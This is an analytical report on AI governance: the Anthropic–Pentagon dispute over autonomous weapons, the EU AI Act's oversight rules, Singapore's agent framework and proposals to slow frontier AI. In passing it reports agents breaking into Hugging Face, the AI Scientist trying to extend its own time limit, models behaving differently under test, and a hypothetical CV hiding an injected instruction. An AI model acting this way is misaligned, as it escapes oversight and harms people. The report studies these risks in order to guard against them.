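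Anthropic's position has two weaknesses. It justified the ban by its knowledge of Claude's failures but published no measurements of how Claude performs in weapons. Its distinction between partial and full autonomy also depends on how well a person checks the targets. If that person rejected only 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 86 of the 99 civilian vehicles would stay on the target list. Trained soldiers with enough time should do much better than testers clicking through prompts, but a rushed approval would give little of the protection Anthropic wants from a human check.

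### The department's case

The department's best argument is that elected officials, rather than companies, should make the rules. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can pass a law on autonomous weapons, but neither can change a company's terms of service. A supplier that forbids one lawful use today might forbid another next year, perhaps during a war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

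*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role beyond those restrictions. Still, if the military had to call Anthropic for an exception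 during an operation, the company would be involved in that operation, even if it meant the offer as a concession.

Congress did not set the limit in question, which weakens the appeal to democracy. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but the specific American rule on human judgement is the department's own directive, so "any lawful use" in this area largely means any use the department permits itself. The department also didn't need to overrule Anthropic to keep control of its policy, because it could buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

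Anthropic and the department were defending different kinds of control. Anthropic was concerned with a person's control over a weapon, which requires someone who understands what it will do and can stop it. The department wanted the state to control its tools, with no supplier able to withhold or limit them. A government can have one kind of control without the other. It might own a fleet of drones outright that no operator can supervise, or its soldiers might examine every target carefully with software that a company can withdraw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon should respond to the relevant human reasons, but their account leaves open whether these include a supplier's reasons.

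### The designation in court

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The ban would have applied even to defence contractors using Claude for work unrelated to the military, such as scheduling staff holidays.

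The formal designation followed on 3 March and relied on two laws. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, each led to a separate case. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage them. Anthropic challenged this designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Judge Rita Lin in California. The second law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

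On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her. She wrote that if the department really had security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed. On 27 August, Lin issued a final ruling that the measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded the secretary's powers under section 3252.

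Her reasons relied heavily on the department's own conduct. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Lin did not question the department's right to choose another supplier.

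The D.C. court ruled the other way on 8 April, refusing to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In its order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for the designation. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the department reconsidered the designation at Anthropic's request and kept it.

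Lin's August ruling therefore left one designation in force. In early September the department told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael also said publicly that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

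On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court treated unpredictability, which was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, as a reason to let the secretary decide.

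The ruling may discourage other suppliers from setting limits. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in the case, also complained of new uncertainty for contractors.

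On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban. Neither court has decided whether AI models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a supplier should have a say in that decision.

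### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. The agreement covers classified systems, and OpenAI published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. It opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

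OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published is narrower. It bars the technology from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement but not human approval of each strike, so the Pentagon could argue that a weapon it has approved needs no further human control. The clause would then forbid only what the Pentagon already forbids itself.

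The two sides might also disagree about which version of the policy applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's rules, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published language and a long line of Supreme Court decisions that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives them some support, because the sentence about testing dates the directive, but the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date.

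OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The department can use it only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and OpenAI's security-cleared engineers are "in the loop". OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signals. But a model in a data centre could also choose targets and send them to a weapon by radio, and OpenAI's classifiers or staff would have to detect this. DiNapoli complains that "in the loop" is vague elsewhere, and it is just as vague here, because OpenAI doesn't explain what its engineers would see or whether they could stop an operation.

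These arrangements give OpenAI more technical power over the military's use of its model than Anthropic ever had. If the department had mainly feared that a supplier could interfere with its systems, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more than Anthropic's. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, accepted in writing that the law and the department's own policy set the limits.

### Whether refusing made a difference

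The department obtained a frontier model for all lawful purposes despite Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, but OpenAI said that several other frontier developers generally shared its red lines. Both statements could be true if those developers hold the red lines as company policy but don't insist on them in contracts. In that case, the red lines do little to bind the military.

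Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In the example of two firms choosing between caution and speed, a penalty on the fast firm could make caution the better choice. Here the government penalised the firm that insisted on a limit, and a rival took the work.

Anthropic had just justified dropping its pledge to pause by saying that another company would likely take its place. Two days later, it rejected the department's terms even though another company could step in. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic expected to lose one customer by refusing the weapons terms, but to lose its place at the frontier by pausing. The government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor made the potential loss from refusing much larger.

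The refusal may still have affected the terms others obtained. OpenAI negotiated while the dispute was in the news, and it claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The department had a reason to show it could reach a deal with a company that professed the same limits. But OpenAI says it had been preparing its safeguards for classified use anyway, and the additions it announced on 2 March concerned surveillance, not weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the dispute also mattered to people whose employers might otherwise have accepted looser terms without discussion.

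A supplier has more influence when the customer can't easily replace its product. In late March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was deeply embedded in military systems. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The department evidently wanted Anthropic's technology while calling the company a risk. If every developer of comparable models had refused to supply them for autonomous weapons, the department would have had to accept the limit, build its own model or force a company to supply one, as Hegseth had already threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

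## Rules for human oversight in the European Union and Singapore

The Pentagon wrote its own rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons and can change it without congressional approval. The European Union legally requires human oversight for many civilian uses of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act, which doesn't cover military systems, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Singapore has published detailed voluntary guidance for companies on AI agents.

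Both approaches cover an agent that handles job applications. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a trainee scheme. It buys an agent that scores them overnight, invites the 200 highest-scoring applicants to interview and emails rejections to the other 1,800. One of the employer's recruiters is responsible for overseeing the agent.

### What Article 14 requires

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how autonomous it is. A client alert from the law firm Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. The recruitment agent is therefore high-risk. An agent that tidies an office's shared files generally isn't, even if it deletes documents without asking.

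The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight. The provider, here the company that sells the agent, can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or both. It might build a delay into outgoing email and tell the employer to have someone read a sample of the rejections. The measures must also address misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an employer using the scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss.

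Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". She must be able to understand the agent's abilities and limits, and to watch for malfunctions. For example, the provider might warn her that the agent scores foreign qualifications unreliably, and alert her if it rejects far more women than men. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 87 could mean that an applicant meets 87% of the requirements, ranks above 87% of the others or has an 87% chance of doing well in the job.

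The Act also explicitly requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias. A provider could display a warning at almost no cost. It could also have the recruiter judge some applications before seeing their scores, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested for supervisors of agents. This would take longer but probably do more good. Article 14 doesn't specify either method.

The recruiter must be free to disregard, override or reverse a result, or not to use the agent at all. She must also be able to stop it in a "safe state". If she stops it halfway through the night, it may have rejected 900 people and left 900 waiting. A safe state would mean that no more messages go out and that the employer has an exact list of who has received one. Reversing a decision is harder, because someone the agent wrongly rejected may have accepted another job by the time the recruiter writes again.

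The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the reference page *EU AI Act human oversight*. The recruiter should know what the trainees will do, have learned the agent's weak points and be able to hold back the shortlist even if a manager wants it that morning. Together, the two articles cover the knowledge, view and power that control requires. Neither mentions time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

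Article 14 is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. Job applicants are not protected by any equally specific check.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment. The new dates cover the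 first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these sections contain both articles.

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports, six days before the old deadline. It did not change the wording of Article 14. It also added some restrictions to the Act, including a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent.

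The amendments aimed to simplify the Act and reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness, had called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a more practical reason, which is that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Without them, a vendor has to guess how a regulator will judge its explanations or its stop button. A large company can pay lawyers for advice, but a start-up may not be able to.

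Delay can also harm competitiveness. Vendors that had already redesigned their products lose some of the benefit, while those that waited save money. Within Europe, the rules wouldn't have favoured foreign companies, because the Act covers anyone who sells AI there. European vendors could still be at a disadvantage abroad, where rivals with no such duties can offer a cheaper agent. The argument about standards is a more convincing reason for delay. The fixed dates limit the harm, because companies help to write the standards and would have had a reason to work slowly if the rules could start only once the standards were ready.

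Until then, data protection law gives European applicants some protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and in many cases gives them a right to human intervention. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that organisations planning for oversight take cues from that law, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

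### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool by saying that a person has the final say, and if the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

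Green wrote about governments, but his argument applies equally to the recruitment agent. The vendor can say that the employer makes the decisions, and the employer can say that its recruiter checked them, though the recruiter may have just clicked through 1,800 rejections on a screen. The evidence that overseers' attention flags, and that they may lose skill, supports the first part of his argument. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, claiming there is no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong, since participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve each action blocked most of the assistant's overreach.

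Defenders of a legal duty can reply that it gives providers a reason to make human oversight possible. A vendor that voluntarily adds readable explanations and an email delay has a slower, more expensive product than its rivals, whereas a legal duty makes every vendor in the market do something similar. Article 14 also treats oversight as a backstop, especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A vendor therefore can't lawfully offer a human reviewer as a substitute for a sound system.

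The strength of this incentive depends on enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million, and more for very large companies, according to *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* on the compliance website Agent Liability EU. Suppose a workable review screen would cost a vendor €500,000 and bring in no extra sales. A vendor that considers only money will build it if it lowers the chance of a €15 million fine by more than 3.3 percentage points. If the likely fine is €1.5 million, the screen has to lower the chance of a fine by more than 33 points.

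Authorities also need evidence of what the human reviewer could see at the time of the review. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission platform, distinguishes this evidence from a record that a review took place. A regulator that accepts the record alone will encourage the practice Green fears.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Much of this could work for recruitment. A vendor could plant 50 wrongly rejected applications among ordinary ones and report how many the recruiters catch, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its testers' prompts. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test. Until a standard or a regulator does, Green's objection is only partly answered.

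### Singapore's principles for agents

Singapore's government launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents regardless of their use.

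In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, added a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report sets out ten principles. Six bear most directly on control, and the table applies them to the recruitment agent.

| Principle | In the recruitment agent | Main cost | Closest duty in the EU's AI Act |
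|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read applications for one vacancy and draft emails, but can't open staff records or delete anything | Setting permissions for each vacancy | None by name |
| Traceable identity | It has its own account, linked to the recruiter who authorised it | Keeping a register of agents and their credentials | None by name |
| Auditability | A log that it can't alter records every score and message | Storing the log and protecting applicants' data | Article 12: automatic logs |
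| Interruptibility | Emails wait for a day, and the recruiter can stop them from a separate system | Slower replies to applicants | Article 14: stop, override and reverse |
| Legibility | It displays the evidence behind each score in ordinary language | Extra computing and reading time | Articles 13 and 86: interpretable output, and explanations for people affected |
| Human oversight | It contacts nobody until the recruiter has approved the shortlist | Recruiters' working hours | Articles 14 and 26 |

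The framework makes none of the six binding in Singapore. In the EU, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will bind the recruitment agent's provider or the employer from December 2027. Article 86 is not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are. Applicants may therefore have to wait for their explanations too. Casper and Mindermann describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement between governments, although it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

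Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task requires. IMDA recommends enforcing this through the software around the agent, because an agent can ignore or forget an instruction in its prompt. The recruitment agent needs such limits because strangers write the documents it reads. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to forward the other applicants' details. The attack fails if the agent can't send email by itself, even if it tries to follow the instruction.

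A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, works under similar limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation specifying which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware blocks anything else. An employer could likewise authorise an agent to send 200 invitations for one vacancy.

Withholding data from an agent also protects applicants from unintended misuse. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. Denying a recruitment agent access to applicants' health records prevents those records from influencing its scores.

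Traceable identity establishes which agent acted and on whose authority. If the agent writes from the recruiter's account, the employer may be unable to tell which of them rejected an applicant. Casper and Mindermann report growing agreement that an agent should act openly on a person's behalf instead of appearing to be that person. IMDA adds that the agent shouldn't have wider permissions than the person who authorised it. This becomes complicated if the agent creates a temporary helper for every hundred CVs, because most identity systems assume a single, lasting individual with fixed permissions. Identity also satisfies only part of the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed, because it can lead investigators to the recruiter without ensuring that she understands the agent.

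An audit log may show that an applicant scored 41 and received a rejection at 2:13 a.m. That record makes the decision auditable because it is enough to reconstruct what happened, but the decision is legible only if it comes with a reason that the recruiter can understand. Workday, a large seller of personnel software, has a recruiting agent that presents each recommendation with the data it considered, the main factors and any notable uncertainties.

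Such explanations can be misleading. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An employer could check by removing a two-year career gap from an application and having the agent score it again. If the score jumps but the original explanation did not mention the gap, the explanation left out something important. Checking a few dozen applications this way takes little time compared with reading thousands of explanations that may be wrong.

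To keep an agent interruptible, the stop mechanism must be somewhere the agent can't tamper with it. The AI Scientist system, for example, tried to extend its own time limit. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which Casper and Mindermann describe, first slows the agent's use of tools or cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. Google Cloud suggests grouping actions so that an operator can undo them together. An operator can't undo an email that an applicant has read, so the recruitment agent needs a delay before sending. An employer that waits a day may lose its best applicants to a faster one, which gives vendors a commercial reason to make the delay short or optional.

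IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, has people decide on shortlisting and final selection, and trains them to expect mistakes about unusual careers and applicants with little recorded history. X0PA and Workday are describing their own products and give no figures for how often recruiters overrule the agents, so their accounts are better evidence that this oversight is feasible than of how well it works.

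The framework also shows how a company can keep approvals manageable. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. By these tests, an agent could answer an applicant's question about the interview venue automatically, but it should get approval before rejecting an applicant.

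Casper and Mindermann suggest giving agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. This could save a lot of staff time, but an employer needs a sound way to measure reliability. If the employer measures it by how rarely the recruiter overrules the agent, a tired recruiter will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and draws heavily on what developers already do. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report covers agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised, but not agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. The principles therefore suit a faulty recruitment agent better than agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

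### When the agent is faster than its overseer

Suppose the recruiter needs three minutes to read an application and check its score. Checking the 1,800 rejections would take her 90 hours, but the agent sends them all before she gets to work. She finds out the next morning that it has penalised everyone with a foreign degree.

Under Article 14, a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee an agent that finishes while its overseer is asleep. The article requires oversight while the system is in use, and the agent's autonomy calls for stronger measures. The vendor could answer that it supplied explanations and a stop button, and that the employer chose to run the agent at night. The employer would then have to explain why it assigned nobody to the night run. Article 14 sets no maximum speed and doesn't explicitly require approval before an agent sends a message. The outcome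 would therefore depend largely on the coming standards and on how regulators interpret "appropriate and proportionate".

Singapore's framework addresses this failure directly. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for human oversight to stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm, and it lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. It also recommends blocking an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. An employer that followed this advice would find 1,800 unsent emails in the morning, and the recruiter could still correct the scores before sending them. The applicants would have waited a few hours longer.

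She would also have 1,800 approvals to give. IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the agent. If she approved the whole batch in half an hour, an average of one second per person, the employer would know that the check had failed but would still need a better one.

One option is to check a random sample before releasing the batch. If the agent has wrongly rejected 5% of these applicants, or 90 people, a sample of 60 has a chance of about

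1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

of including at least one of them, and takes three hours to read. If the error affects only 1%, or 18 people, the chance falls to about 45%, and she would need to read some 300 applications, or 15 hours' worth, to get back to 95%. These figures assume that she recognises every mistake she reads. If she recognises only half, the chance of finding a 5% error in the sample of 60 falls to 78%.

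Sampling therefore catches common faults but often misses rare ones. IMDA also recommends automated monitoring, which could compare rejection rates between groups of applicants and would probably detect the problem with foreign degrees within minutes. Both checks would miss a single applicant whose unusual career the agent misjudged. The employer could let such applicants request a human review, which is slower but doesn't depend on the recruiter finding the mistake.

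An employer in Singapore that skips all these checks doesn't breach the framework, although it may be liable under other laws if its agent does harm. It also has little commercial reason to insist on them, because the applicants bear most of the harm. An employer with 2,000 applications can fill its trainee scheme even if the agent overlooks some excellent people, and it may never learn that it missed them.

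Article 14 can better protect those applicants because it will apply to every vendor in the European market and protects fundamental rights, among other interests. Singapore's guidance is clearer about what the vendor should build. European standards could combine the two by requiring recruitment agents to wait for a person's approval before sending rejections.

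## Proposals to slow all frontier developers together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing some AI development, without stopping all of it, so that safeguards can keep up. Development is automated when AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories feared that automation could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

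The signatories wanted developers to have the option of slowing down together, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, propose a speed, or name anyone to set it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that they "don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

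In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, almost a quarter of them anonymous. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. He noticed that xAI was missing.

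Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording was far too mild. Mowshowitz replied that its vagueness let people with very different views of the danger sign. The wording also left others to work out what pacing would involve.

### What Amodei proposed

In June, Amodei proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside evaluators would test each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape control, and to automate AI research in ways that make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations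 (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers) by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to accelerate AI research sharply over the summer, and the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not learn much from them about how agents go wrong. With current models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly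 reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation that would put much of this into effect. The table lists its main measures.

| Measure | How it would protect human control | What a regulator would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Staff would look for dangers before the model can do much damage | Whether the assessment is sound on alignment, monitoring and security |
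| Mandatory tests by an agency or licensed outsiders | People who don't profit from the model would judge it too | What the model can do, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Evaluators with roughly the access of employees | Outsiders could watch training and incidents as they happen | Whether safeguards work as the company describes them |
| Power to block release, training or internal use | Somebody other than the developer could stop a dangerous model | How likely serious harm is, and whether safety has kept up with capability |
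| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | People would have time to study a model before it shapes its successor | How much stronger the model is, and what staff use it for |

The power to block training and internal use goes further than the June plan, which concerned deployment. This matters because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that could act only at release would probably have had no authority over it.

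The American government already blocks some models without such a law. In the two months before the employees' statement, officials used export controls to get Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Nolan says officials make these decisions with few rules and little transparency. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

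Any such procedure would still involve hard judgements. METR's reviewers, who know the field well, weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment, and a new agency would have the same difficulty. OpenAI has also published a blueprint for regulation, under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. Amodei's list has the same weakness, since an agency needs a test it trusts before it can fairly block a model for failing it.

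### How the waiting period would work

Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. Companies have used AI to make smaller improvements to AI for years, so the law has to specify which uses it restricts. Under his plan, a developer could not use a significantly stronger model to make future models more capable until the waiting period ended, and an agency could extend that period.

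If, with no limit, each model helped build the next in half the time the previous step took, steps of 120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on would all fit into 240 days, even if the series never ended. A minimum wait of 60 days per step would allow at most six steps a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The limit has little effect while progress is slow, but a large effect if progress accelerates sharply.

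The wait limits how often one model can improve the next, but not how large each improvement is. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small updates, none of them "significantly" better than the one before. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%, so the regulator would have to compare each version with the last one that completed its wait rather than with the previous version.

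Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Lifland recommends a longer wait.

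Anthropic's staff must initially wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models to let safety and security catch up. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

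Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI research became automated, it would delay that automation by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four.

Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can end them as freely as it withdrew its pledge to pause. Parekh notes that shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors penalize a developer for modest restraint.

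### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would go further than the slowdown Amodei wants. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had working rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also require the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill has not become law.

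The two plans differ most in what happens while the government is getting ready. Under Amodei's plan, developers carry on unless an agency stops them, whereas the bill would require them to stop until the agency was ready. If Congress took three years to fund and staff the agency, under Amodei's plan the agency could not use its power to block models during that time, while the bill would halt advanced development for the full three years.

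A ban on superintelligence also has to define it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This definition may cover products already on sale. OpenAI released Astra on the day the proposed ban was announced, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The magazine Reason later argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Sanders may not mind, since he also wants a pause, but legislators who only want to stop a future danger might not vote for the bill.

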